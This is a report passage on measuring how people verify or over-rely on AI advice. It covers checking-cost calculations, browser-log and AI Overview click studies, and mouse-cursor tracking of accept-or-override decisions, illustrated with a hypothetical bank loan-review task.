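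Suppose an insurer's AI recommends which small claims to pay. A wrong payment costs £10, a check costs £0.50 of a clerk's time, and checking reveals 60% of errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a check saves 0.10 × 0.6 × £10 = £0.60 on average, which is more than it costs. At 95% it saves only £0.30, so the clerk should accept the advice without checking. The saving equals the cost when the AI's accuracy is p = 1 − 0.50/(0.6 × 10), or about 91.7%. A clerk who minimises cost therefore checks every claim below that accuracy and none above it. Real people change more gradually, but in the simulated chemical plant, too, checking dropped clearly only once alarms were right 90% of the time.

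Researchers who want to observe people checking AI advice may see less checking when the AI is better. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argues that people put in less effort as algorithmic advice improves, so a better algorithm can lead to worse joint results. According to a summary of the paper, the test was a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés, some with algorithmic recommendations. The recruiters were more likely to leave the work to the AI when the quality of its advice was too high.

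The value of d should count only the errors that a person would miss without the check. In the prescribing experiment, students with incorrect alerts avoided the danger 54.1% of the time after opening the decisive page and 17.2% of the time without opening it. If opening the page caused the whole difference, the check added about 37 percentage points. With d = 0.37 in the insurance example, a check saves only £0.37 when the advice is 90% accurate, so it no longer covers its cost.

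Checking can also lead people to reject good advice. Suppose a check makes the clerk wrongly refuse 2% of the valid claims that the AI recommends paying, and each wrong refusal also costs £10. At 90% accuracy, these refusals cost an average of 0.90 × 0.02 × £10 = £0.18 per check. This reduces the benefit of checking from £0.60 to £0.42, which is less than the check costs.

Effort can matter even after a person has been shown a mistake worth correcting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. The extra work raises c, and a favourable attitude probably raises a person's estimate of p.

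The bank can use the rule to test why its officers stop early. It can tell some officers that the AI is right 80% of the time and others 95%, and set the AI's real accuracy to match. It can also vary the bonus for a right decision and the delay before a cell opens. Officers who weigh the benefit of checking against the time it takes should check more when the AI is less accurate, when the bonus is larger and when cells open faster. If both accuracy groups check equally rarely, they are probably using the recommendation as a shortcut.

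Under the rule, whether a check is worthwhile depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of boards, checking reveals 60% of its errors, and a check takes 15 seconds of an officer's time, worth 6 cents. With a bonus of 10 cents for a right decision, the check earns the officer only 0.3 cents on average, so skipping it makes sense. If a wrong decision on a real loan would lose the bank $8,000, the same check would save the bank $240 on average.

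*Does AI Help or Harm?* shows that a similar gap can arise even when one person faces both the gains and the costs, if others judge only the quality of the decision. In its example, 10% of patients are severely ill and gain 3 points from a treatment, 30% gain 1 point, and the other 60% lose 3. Without AI, a doctor pays for tests before deciding. The decisions earn an average of 0.364 points per patient and the tests cost 0.244, for a net gain of 0.120.

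An AI then identifies every severely ill patient without error, and the doctor treats them all. Among the remaining patients, the treatment would harm twice as many as it would help, and telling them apart is no longer worth the cost of the tests. The doctor therefore stops testing and treats none of them. Decisions now earn 0.300 points per patient, nearly 18% less than before. The doctor is better off because there are no tests to pay for, but the patients do worse, even though the advice was perfectly accurate and the doctor responded to it sensibly.

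The model also covers steering. In a second example, a person sorts cases into three important categories and one routine one. Advice that a case is probably routine draws attention away from the important categories, and decisions get about 0.6% worse on average. When there are only two possible answers, such as true or false, advice provably never lowers the average quality of decisions for someone who knows how reliable it is and searches optimally. So if people in a true-or-false task decide worse on average with advice than without it, sensible savings of effort can't be the whole explanation. They must be misjudging the advice, their own knowledge or the value of a check.

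## Recording how people check chatbots and AI search summaries

On the loan board, the bank chose the twelve cells and knew which one exposed the wrong recommendation, but an officer can check a chatbot's answer anywhere on the web. Suppose Dana and Luis each ask a chatbot whether an applicant's employer, a small haulage firm, is still trading. The chatbot says yes, but the firm closed in March. The official company register lists the closure, so its page on the firm is the decisive item. The same fact may appear in a local news story or in the two lines of text under a search result, and an officer who lives nearby may already know it. The bank can't put covers on all of these, so it has to record which pages officers visit.

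### What a browser extension records

The usual tool is a browser extension, a small program that participants add to their own browser. A simple one notes the address (URL) of whichever tab is at the front. Luis's log might look like this, in minutes and seconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Chatbot comes to the front |
| 0:40 | Search results for the firm's name |
| 0:55 | Company register, page on the firm |
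| 1:20 | Chatbot |
| 1:35 | Luis submits his answer |

Luis had the register open for 25 seconds, but the log doesn't show whether he scrolled down to the line about the closure. Dana's log stops at the search results. If the text under the first result reads "Dissolved 14 March", she may have learned as much as Luis without clicking anything. Her count of opened sources would still be zero.

Researchers can record more than addresses, but every kind of record has gaps:

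| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tabs and URLs | Which pages came to the front, in what order and for how long | What the person read on each page |
| Link clicks | Which search results or cited sources the person opened | Answers the person read on the results page itself |
| Chat messages | Follow-up questions and requests for sources | Whether the person doubted the answer or just wanted to know more |
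| Scrolling, copying and pauses | How far down a page the person went and what they took from it | Whether they understood it |

All of them also miss searches on a phone and prior knowledge.

Extensions differ in how much they collect. The one in *The Decision to Verify* recorded only the active tab. *SearchLog* also records what people type, the text under the pointer, a copy of each results page and the AI summary. None of the six other tools that its developers compared it with records the summary. The summary for the same query may change from one day to the next, so researchers need a copy to establish later what a participant saw. A fuller record is also more intrusive. *SearchLog* hides passwords, and its developers advise running it only in sessions that a researcher starts and stops. They also warn that it will need updating whenever Google or Bing changes the layout of its pages.

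A detailed record can show behaviour that a list of visited addresses would miss. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people rank survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot's help. The researchers planted plausible false information in the chatbot's replies and measured overreliance by how much of it reached people's final answers. An extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of three seconds or more. The people who relied least on the chatbot read the task carefully at the start and edited text after pasting it. Those who relied on it most skipped that reading and pasted whole sections at once. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but still adopted the false information. A researcher who had only the chat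 messages might have counted that question as a check. These patterns are correlations from one group of participants, so the bank would need to confirm them on its own officers before using them to flag careless work.

Researchers can also ask people to think aloud while they search. Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, did this with 22 people who could use both a chatbot and ordinary web search. According to *The Decision to Verify*, several of them considered the chatbot more reliable because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". They were comparing the answers with what they already believed, a weak check that logs don't record.

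### People who always check and people who never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each page showed a chatbot's answer from the start, and people had to wait ten seconds before they could move on. The chatbot was right on three questions, chosen at random, and wrong on the other three. Some people got a neutral chatbot, and others got a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Everyone could ask the chatbot more questions, press the search button or go anywhere else on the web. The researchers sorted the logged web addresses into AI sources, such as other chatbots and Google's AI summaries, and ordinary web pages.

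Most people opened web pages either for every question or for none. Of the 199 people, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page for each of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for only some questions. About 13% used no source at all, not even a further message to the chatbot. People described themselves as more selective than their behavior showed. When the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong.

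Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people opened a web page (p = 0.92). The particular question made almost none either. The researchers' statistical model estimates how much people differ from each other after it has taken the other measured factors into account, and it gives this variance as 28.50. Chance variation in a model of this type has a fixed variance of 3.29, so the share that belongs to the person is:

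28.50 / (28.50 + 3.29) ≈ 90%

People didn't check wrong answers more often than correct ones, which makes sense because the wrong answers were plausible and people can't react to an error before noticing it. They might have searched for longer once a page contradicted the chatbot, but the researchers modelled only whether people opened any page, not how many they opened after finding a contradiction.

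Trust was the strongest predictor of checking. People who agreed more with statements such as "AI chatbots are reliable" were much less likely to open web pages or other AI sources. They were also more likely to send the chatbot further messages, so counting these messages as checks would have made the most trusting people look the most careful. The paper treats trust as an attitude that people brought with them, but the researchers measured it after the six questions, so the direction of the effect is less certain than the paper suggests. Someone who had checked every answer and found three wrong might well have trusted chatbots less by then.

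Opening more AI sources predicted higher accuracy, but opening more ordinary web pages did not. The researchers then separated differences between people from differences between each person's questions. People who used more AI sources overall were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they used more of them than usual. The visits may not have helped, and the people who make them may just be better at such questions. This is weak support for the paper's suggestion that people could verify a chatbot's answers with other AI tools. Neither kind of visit predicted accuracy on the questions where the chatbot was wrong, which are the ones that matter for overreliance.

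The choice of questions may explain why web pages didn't help. The researchers looked for questions on which sources conflict and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, Colombia has more plant species than Venezuela, according to the most recent statistics, but Wikipedia's list of the most biodiverse countries ranked Venezuela higher. Someone who checked the chatbot's wrong answer, Venezuela, against that list would have found it confirmed. The log would record a visit to a reputable page, even though the visit made the error more convincing. The bank could avoid this problem by listing the pages that contain the right answer in advance and recording whether officers reach one.

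People had roughly twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer from the warm chatbot as with one from the neutral chatbot. They were no less likely to open other sources, so a URL log alone would have missed the effect on their answers.

All 199 participants had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether having one made them search less. Many people left the survey when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may be more trusting or more diligent than average. Some participants may also have answered in a separate browser window to avoid the tracking.

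### Asking the same tool again

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) included a group without AI. In spring 2023, 90 people each made five choices between two cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a search tool based on the language model GPT-3.5. The tool answered in sentences and couldn't refer back to earlier questions. The fifth choice was the same for everyone and included a car whose cargo space the tool tended to get wrong.

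| Average | Search engine | AI search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choices, first four pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choices, fifth pair | 93% | 47% |

The query logs show how many questions the 51 people with the AI tool asked on the fifth pair, where 47% of them chose correctly. Thirty asked one question, and 23 of those got a wrong reply and made the wrong choice. Most of the 23 had pasted in the whole question. Ten people asked two questions, and six of them chose correctly. The other 11 asked four or more, and all of them chose correctly.

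The 11 people who asked more questions were searching differently, not checking the tool's replies. They got accurate replies from the start, probably because they asked for one measurement at a time, which the tool handled better. Nobody who received a wrong reply asked again about a particular car or measurement. Researchers therefore have to read the queries, as well as count them, to tell whether any of them tested an earlier answer.

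In a second experiment with 120 people and three pairs of cars, everyone used an AI tool, and some saw colours on the figures in its replies. Red meant that the model had assigned a probability of 50% or less to the number it gave. On the last pair, where the first reply was often wrong, 26% of people without colours chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks only and 58% of those who saw both red and green. Among people who began by asking for the whole comparison at once, the log shows what changed:

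| Group | Asked a useful follow-up on the second pair (reply usually right) | Asked a useful follow-up on the third pair (reply often wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Without colours | At most 2 of 19 | At most 2 of 19 |
| With colours | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

The colours seem to have led people to check the replies that needed it. However, the researchers had given the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the last pair, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. A real chatbot may repeat its mistake when asked again, so the experiment probably overstates how much people gain by using a tool to check its own answers.

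### Who watched the part with the answer

A video player can record which seconds a person watched, whereas with a web page researchers usually know only that it was open. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, 917 people answered 8,253 questions about news and history videos. Each answer was in one segment of one video, so that segment was the decisive item. The researchers counted it as watched if the person had played more than half of it before answering.

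Each person answered three rounds of three questions, using either short videos (under a minute) or long ones (one to five minutes). One group had only the videos. The second also had a helpful AI assistant. The third had an assistant that was helpful for two rounds, then gave plausible false answers in the last. This order gave people time to learn that the assistant was reliable before it failed.

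People in the group without AI watched the segment before 75.2% of their answers, compared with no more than about half in the groups with an assistant. People were assigned to the groups at random, so this is good evidence that the assistant made them search less. Between the first and last rounds, the share of answers that people gave after asking the assistant without watching the segment rose by about 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones.

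Skipping the segment reduced accuracy only slightly when the assistant was right. Without AI, people who skipped it were about 30 points less accurate on short videos than those who watched it, and 37 points less accurate on long ones. With the helpful assistant, the gaps were only 5 and 8 points. When the assistant gave false answers, accuracy among people who skipped the segment fell to around 20%. Those who watched it did much better, scoring only 9 points below the group without AI on short videos and 5 points below it on long ones. On average, people rated their confidence at about 4.5 out of 5 whether or not the assistant gave false answers.

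Comparing people who watched with people who didn't is less reliable than comparing the groups, because people chose for themselves whether to watch, and having an assistant affected that choice. Without AI, only a quarter of answers came from people who had skipped the segment. In the last round with the deceptive assistant, the share was 45% for short videos and 60% for long ones, so the people who skipped included many who would have watched without an assistant. The 20% therefore can't be read as the effect of not watching.

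People with the helpful assistant finished faster than the group without AI. With the deceptive assistant, people given short videos were 1.5% slower than that group, perhaps because some had become suspicious and gone back to the videos. The logged sequences support this explanation, since for long videos 13.8% of people with the deceptive assistant asked it and then watched the segment, compared with 9.9% of those with the helpful one.

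### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's AI writes in answer to a search, usually shown above the list of results. Millions of people see them without asking for them, so researchers have studied them in everyday browsing as well as in experiments.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, used the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. These people made 68,879 different searches, and about 18% of the searches produced an Overview. The researchers classified each visit to a results page by what the person did next:

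| Next action | Page with an Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The researchers inferred these actions from web addresses. If the next address matched a link on the results page, they counted a click on that link, and if the person left the browser for five seconds or more, they counted the session as over. To find out which pages had an Overview, they loaded every search again on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the original, so some people may have seen a different page from the one the researchers saved. They also kept only the first three sources in each Overview, so they could have missed clicks on a fourth.

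Searches with an Overview were longer and more often phrased as questions than other searches, and people might click less after such searches anyway. Someone who types "how many grams in an ounce" needs one number, which may appear on the results page with or without AI. Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and grammar of the search and for each person's habits, and the differences in behavior remained. They still make no causal claim, because they couldn't control for everything that makes a search easy to answer.

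### What randomising adds

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to change the page as well as record it. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and observed them for two weeks. One group saw Google as usual. For a second group, the extension removed each AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95% of people in each group noticed no change or weren't sure. In both groups, the extension recorded which searches had triggered an Overview, so the researchers could compare those searches with the Overview shown and with it removed.

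| Average clicks per search on unpaid results | Google as usual | Overviews removed |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that triggered an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches that didn't | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The top row gives the main result, a fall of 1 − 0.38/0.61 = 38%. With Overviews, 72% of these searches ended with no such click, compared with 54% without Overviews. The bottom row is a test of the method. The extension had nothing to remove from those pages, so the groups should have behaved alike, and the small difference between them was not statistically significant. In a later account drawing on a revised analysis, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8%.

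The table also shows how far off a comparison without randomising would have been. People using Google as usual made 0.38 clicks per search with an Overview and 0.63 per search without one, a gap of 0.25. Among people who never saw an Overview, the same two kinds of search still differed by 0.05. So the type of search explains about a fifth of the gap, and the Overviews explain most of the rest. The simple comparison would have been roughly right in this sample, but nobody could have known that without the second group.

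Randomising also makes gaps in a log less damaging. If people do some searches on a phone, the log misses those searches in both groups. If some people already know the answer, randomising spreads them evenly between the groups. The missing searches distort the comparison only if the Overviews themselves lead people to switch devices. Agarwal and Sen reduced this risk by recruiting only people who said Chrome was their only browser. Their extension also checked recent browsing history to exclude people who used the computer mostly for surveys. Afterwards they asked whether people had moved any browsing to another device, and the answers were similar in both groups.

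These safeguards fail if more people leave one group than another. A third group went straight to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, and averaged 0.36 clicks per search across all searches, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual. But many in this group removed the extension or installed another to get around it. Those who stayed probably minded AI Mode least, and the researchers treat this group's results as exploratory.

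The effect of Overviews on clicks came almost entirely from those at the top of the page, where removing the Overview raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. For Overviews lower down, clicks per search were 0.68 with the Overview and 0.69 without it. Google chooses each Overview's position, so the two sets of searches may differ in other ways. The researchers would need to randomize the position to be sure it caused the difference.

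### Why a missing click is not always a missing check

The 38% drop in clicks is a clear case of search truncation, but it doesn't mean that 38% fewer people checked the advice. People whose Overviews had been removed had no AI advice to check on the results page. They clicked to find an answer, and people don't need to do that when an Overview already contains the answer.

A person can also check an Overview without clicking. They can compare it with the few lines shown for each result below it, and three different websites that agree with it are reasonable support. They can compare it with their rough idea of the answer, or search again in different words, which Chapekis and colleagues counted as continuing to search rather than as a click. Some answers, such as a film's release date, aren't worth checking.

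Conversely, a click isn't always a check. Dana might read that a haulage firm is still trading, then open its website to find a phone number. A click on a source cited in the Overview is the nearest thing to a check in these records, and it happened on 1% of visits in the browsing data. Some of those people will have wanted to read more about the subject. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on the sites they opened or how quickly they left. This gives no sign that the remaining clicks were mainly quick confirmations, though a quick visit to confirm something may look the same as a quick exit from a disappointing page.

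Neither study reports whether the Overviews were right, so neither can measure overreliance. To measure it, the bank would need to combine the extension with its own task. It could replace live summaries with stored ones, some of them wrong, and log whether officers open a page that reveals the error. It should also ask officers beforehand what they know about the topic, and save the full text of the results page so that it can tell whether the answer was visible without a click. The bank should do this in a test session, where it can correct the false summaries at the end, because altering people's everyday searches could leave someone with false information about a medicine or a contract.

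### When fewer visits cost no accuracy

*A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) compared people using ChatGPT with people using Google on tasks where they had to pick the best of several options. Both groups could visit other websites. According to *The Decision to Verify*, the chatbot users visited fewer, and their choices were no worse. But the same paper cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people with AI help on medical questions checked other sources less and answered less accurately than people without it.

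Both results are possible because the cost of skipping a visit depends on how often the advice is wrong. The experiment on delivery cars shows this within one group. With the AI tool, people made fewer queries and chose as well as the search-engine group on the first four pairs, then did 46 points worse on the pair the tool got wrong. If the two groups are equally accurate whenever the tool is right, the average loss from using the tool is:

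loss = 46 points × share of tasks on which the tool tends to err

If that share is 3%, the loss is about 1.4 points, which an experiment with a few hundred people would probably miss. The researchers would report that AI search was faster and just as accurate. Yet more than half of the people who saw one of the tool's errors would have made the wrong choice, compared with about 7% of those using the search engine. A study that logs fewer visits and finds no loss of accuracy therefore needs to report the cases with wrong advice separately, and to include enough of them to detect a difference.

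## Tracking the cursor while people accept or override advice

A page log doesn't show which parts of an open page a person read, or whether they hesitated over their answer. Researchers have tried to learn both by recording the position of the mouse pointer many times a second. On an ordinary page, they use the position to estimate where a person is looking. In a choice between two buttons, they use the shape of the pointer's path to estimate how strongly the person was drawn to the button they didn't choose. The two uses rest on different assumptions, so evidence for one doesn't support the other.

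### How closely the cursor follows the eyes

Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025) recorded pointer and eye movements together to test whether the pointer can stand in for gaze, in *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements on Search Engine Results*. In a laboratory, 47 people looked at Google result pages for products and clicked on the item they would choose. Over 2,776 pages, the pointer was on average 373 pixels from where the person was looking, on a 1,280 by 1,024 pixel screen. That is more than twice the 178 pixels found in an earlier study of web search. The gap was larger vertically than horizontally, which makes it harder to tell which row of a table someone is reading. If the rows of a loan table are 60 pixels high, an officer could easily be reading about applicant C with the pointer on A.

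Cursor data is more informative when a model learns from the whole movement. Latifzadeh and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a person had spent more than the median share of their viewing time on an ad. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of the model's "yes" predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The best scores were 93% for ads in the main list of results and 73% for display ads with pictures and prices. The model needed only the first 5 to 10 seconds of movement to reach these scores.

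The 73% is only six points above what a model would score by always predicting "yes", which is 2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1) = 67% if half the pages are true cases. The network also received the position and size of each ad, so some of its accuracy may come from patterns in where people usually look rather than from the cursor data.

Villaizán-Vallelado, Salvatori and colleagues (2025) used the same recordings in *AdSight* to predict how long people looked at each ad, and they describe their precision as "near-second". That may be good enough for selling advertising, but an officer can read "contract ends next month" in about a second, so an error of that size could make it look as if the officer skipped a record they had read.

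A bank that wants to use the pointer in this way should first record the eye and cursor movements of some of its own officers on its own loan page, then check how often the cursor data correctly show who looked at the employment record. Results from shopping pages may not apply to loan pages, and Latifzadeh and colleagues tested only desktop mice, not trackpads or phones. If the bank can change the page, it can make officers hover over each cell to uncover it, so it doesn't have to guess which cells they looked at.

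### From Start to Accept or Override

Studies of conflict between two responses use a much simpler screen. *Using mouse cursor tracking to investigate online cognition* (Schoemann, O'Hora and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 167 such experiments. Typically, a person clicks a start button at the bottom centre of the screen, so that everyone's pointer starts in the same place, and then moves to one of two response buttons in the upper corners. The software records the pointer's coordinates throughout, on average about 74 times a second.

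In the bank's version, Luis studies a loan file and clicks Start. The AI's recommendation appears, and he moves the pointer to Accept in the upper left corner or Override in the upper right. Researchers who use this method assume that his hand starts moving before he has finished deciding, and that the pointer drifts towards whichever option attracts him at that moment.

Cursor tracking works in some settings. *Hands-on false memories* (Gatti, Marelli and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people classified animals by moving a cursor to the right category. When they correctly classified a whale as a "mammal", the cursor drifted towards "fish" more than it did for typical mammals. Schoemann and colleagues report that other researchers have repeated this kind of result with different set-ups.

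Mouse tracking is attractive for research on advice because the cursor's path might reveal doubts in people who end up giving the expected answer, a benefit that Sidorchuk and Korovkin (2025) stress in their review of the method. For example, two officers may both accept a wrong recommendation, one without doubting it and the other after nearly overriding it.

### Four measures of a path

To compare cursor paths, researchers rescale the screen coordinates so that every path starts at (0, 0). Say Accept is at (−1, 1.5) and Override is at (1, 1.5). Luis moves the cursor in a straight line to (0.4, 0.8), then straight to Accept.

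Maximum deviation is the greatest distance between the path and the straight line from the start to the chosen button. For a button at (a, b), the distance of a point (x, y) from that line is:

distance = |a × y − b × x| / √(a² + b²)

For Luis's turning point, this gives:

|(−1 × 0.8) − (1.5 × 0.4)| / √(1 + 2.25) = 1.4/1.80 ≈ 0.78

No other point on his path is further from the line, so his maximum deviation is 0.78. An officer who went all the way to Override before crossing to Accept would score 1.66. *Decision landscapes* (Zgonnikov, Aleni and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar scale and describes three choices by one participant with maximum deviations of 0.77, 0.23 and 0.02. The movement that scored 0.23 took about twice as long as the one that scored 0.77, so a slower response isn't always more curved.

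The area under the curve is the area between the path and the straight line. Luis's path and the line form a triangle with an area of 0.70. Some researchers, including Georgii, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues (2019) in *The dynamics of self-control*, use the same name for the average angle between the pointer's direction of movement and the direction of the chosen button. Both measures are zero for a straight path, but their other values aren't comparable.

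In their experiment, 62 women made 153 choices between pairs of foods. Paths were straighter when a woman liked the chosen food much more than the other, as the theory predicts. But when the difference in liking was one standard deviation larger, the average angle fell by only 0.004, from about 0.14, or roughly 3%. Researchers can detect such an effect over thousands of choices, but it's far too small to show whether one officer had doubts about one loan.

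Direction changes, or x-flips, are the number of times the pointer reverses between moving left and moving right. Luis has one.

Sample entropy measures how irregular the movement is. The software looks for pairs of short stretches of the path that resemble each other and checks how many still do when each stretch is one step longer:

sample entropy = −ln(pairs that still match / pairs that matched)

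If 30 of 40 pairs still match, the value is −ln(0.75) = 0.29, and if only 10 match, it is 1.39. Researchers read a higher value as more indecision, although a shaky hand or a poor mouse could presumably raise it too.

With so many measures, the bank runs the same risk of false findings as with a click log, so it should choose one measure before collecting data. *Exploring the synthesis of mouse cursor tracking and drift diffusion modeling*, a Dresden study that tries to reduce the number of measures, describes the range as large and often confusing.

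### Other reasons for a curved path

Suppose Ines clicks Start and moves straight up while she is still reading the recommendation. At (0, 0.8) she decides to accept and turns left. Her maximum deviation is 0.8/1.80 = 0.44, although she never moved towards Override. *Pushing forward in embodied cognition* raises this objection to much of the research, arguing that a curve that stays on the chosen button's side may show only that the person decided late. It counts a path as evidence of attraction to the other button only if the path crosses to that button's side. Luis's path passes this stricter test because his turning point is right of centre.

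Even a path that crosses over doesn't show what the conflict was about. Tseng and Damian (2023), in *Exploring the impact of stimulus–stimulus and stimulus–response conflicts on computer mouse trajectories*, found that paths curved more when two parts of what people saw contradicted each other, and also when what they saw clashed with the position of the correct button. On a loan file, the path could bend because an applicant's high income clashes with an expiring contract, or because the officer's view clashes with the AI's. According to *Dissociating sub-processes of aftereffects of completed intentions*, some researchers think curvature can also reflect indecision.

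Accept and Override also aren't equally attractive from the start. In an experiment reported in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people initially leaned towards agreeing with the advice, which is reasonable when most of it is right. Officers with the same habit would move towards Accept almost automatically, so their paths to Override would bend towards Accept and their paths to Accept would be straight, whatever they thought of the file. The bank should therefore compare Accept paths only with other Accept paths.

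Averages can also hide differences between people's paths. Suppose 18 of 20 officers go straight to Accept, while two go to Override first and then switch, each with a maximum deviation of 1.66. The average maximum deviation is 2 × 1.66/20 = 0.17, the same as if all 20 had veered slightly towards Override. *Making decisions about health information on social media* instead sorted paths into four groups: direct paths, late switches, gradual curves and "switchbacks", in which people set off in the right direction, turned away and came back.

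*Lost to translation* treats sudden switches as a nuisance because they suggest that a person made one decision and then another, rather than that two options competed continuously. It identifies them by a sharp turn near the unchosen button. For the bank, though, these switches may be the most useful paths. An officer who reaches Override and then crosses to Accept has very probably considered rejecting the advice, and the bank can count such paths without any theory of continuous competition.

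### Start rules, cursor speed and devices

If officers make up their minds before they touch the mouse, their paths will be straight however much they hesitated. Of the experiments that Schoemann and colleagues reviewed, 60% had no rule about when to start moving, 31% set a time limit for starting, and 8% showed the material only once the pointer was moving. When the reviewers compared the least and most strict of these procedures in data from four studies, straight paths were more common where people could start when they liked.

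The start rule can determine the result. In a task where people chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, the expected effect on cursor paths disappeared when they could start moving whenever they liked. But showing the material only after movement had begun didn't always produce larger effects, and in an animal classification task it produced the smallest effect of the four start rules compared.

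Officers can't study the twelve cells of a loan file while moving a mouse across the screen, so the bank would have to split the task. Officers could first read the file for as long as they wanted, then click Start. The one-word recommendation would appear only after they had moved the pointer up by a tenth of the screen's height, the threshold Georgii and colleagues used for their food pictures. The pointer's path would then reflect how officers react to the advice, but not how they weighed the file.

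Mouse settings can also affect the results. Schoemann and colleagues cite experiments in which effects were larger with a fast cursor than a slow one, and larger when people had to click the button than when they only had to reach it. But only about 17% of the experiments in the review reported the cursor speed, and fewer than 2% reported all eight features the reviewers looked for. If two studies of AI advice disagree, readers may be unable to tell whether the advice or the mouse settings caused the difference.

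The accept button shouldn't always be on the left, because people may move more easily to one side than the other. Gatti and colleagues kept the buttons in the same place for each person and swapped them between people. They also excluded anyone using a trackpad, on which people often move the cursor in several short strokes. Touch screens don't work for this method, because tapping a button leaves no cursor path.

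### Experiments with AI advice

Few researchers have recorded cursor paths while people respond to AI advice. The largest such experiment in this report is *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (Dechant, Poeller and colleagues, 2023), in which 146 people judged whether tweets were too offensive to publish. Each person judged 20 tweets with an AI that was right 90% of the time and the same 20 with one that was right 60% of the time, for 5,840 judgements in total. For each tweet, participants read the text, clicked a button, saw the AI's verdict and moved the cursor to one of two answers in the upper corners of the screen. They then rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in their own decision.

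| Measure | Related to trust | Related to confidence | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | Yes | Yes | 8% |
| Time | Yes | Yes | 3% |
| Distance travelled | Yes | Yes | 0.9% |
| Maximum deviation | No | No | Under 0.1% |
| Area under the curve | No | No | Under 0.1% |

People who trusted the AI more were faster and took shorter paths, but the two standard signs of conflict showed no such relationship. Trust and confidence account for only part of the 8%, because the calculation also included age, gender and the AI's accuracy, and age had the strongest relationship with speed. The analysis also treated the 5,840 judgements as independent, although each person supplied 40 of them. That makes significant results easier to find, so the lack of any for maximum deviation is more notable.

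The design may explain part of this. People read the tweet before they clicked, with no time limit, so many had probably decided before the recording began. The researchers also swapped the answer buttons on half the tweets, so someone who moved towards the wrong corner out of habit would have produced a curve unrelated to the AI. They also did not separate judgements that followed the AI from those that went against it, which is the comparison a bank would mainly want.

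*I Drift Away Therefore I Am In Decisional Conflict* (Wohlschlegel, Jaki and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from humans and algorithms in a laboratory experiment with 50 people and 900 decisions. When people relied on human advice, their cursor paths deviated more and they responded more slowly, while the pattern was the opposite with algorithmic advice. The researchers interpret the longer, more curved paths as a sign that people were revising their beliefs more thoroughly. They suggest that this difference could help explain why people react more harshly to an algorithm's mistakes than to a human's.

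People might move straight to the algorithm's answer because they have checked it and agree, or because they haven't thought about it. The finding on speed also conflicts with the clinical decision support experiment, in which people were slower to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human. The tasks differed, and we can't tell from the available evidence which result is more typical. For now, using cursor paths to study how people accept or override AI advice is mostly a proposal.

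### An experiment that would test the proposal

Cursor paths would be most useful to the bank if they could distinguish officers who misread the employment record from officers who understood it but deferred to the AI, which a click log can't do. If conflict shows up in the paths, they should bend towards the button they didn't choose for officers who deferred, and run straight for those who misread.

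The bank could test this with 100 officers and 40 loan files each:

1. Officers see four facts about one applicant, one at a time, so that everyone sees the employment record. In ten of the files, the finances are strong but the job ends before the loan does.
2. They click Start and move upwards. Half the officers then see the AI's recommendation, which is wrongly "approve" on those ten files. The other half see a row of crosses.
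3. They move to Approve or Refuse. These labels replace Accept and Override, since officers without advice have nothing to accept. Each officer keeps the same sides, and half the officers have them reversed.
4. After each choice, they answer a question about when the applicant's job ends.

The 50 officers with advice would receive 50 × 10 = 500 wrong recommendations. If they followed 30% of them, the bank would have 150 cursor paths to Approve. Suppose the answers to the question showed that officers had understood the record in 90 of these cases and misread it in the other 60. The bank could test whether the 90 paths bend towards Refuse more than the other 60. It should also test whether the bend separates the two groups better than response time alone, which is easier to record and works on any device.

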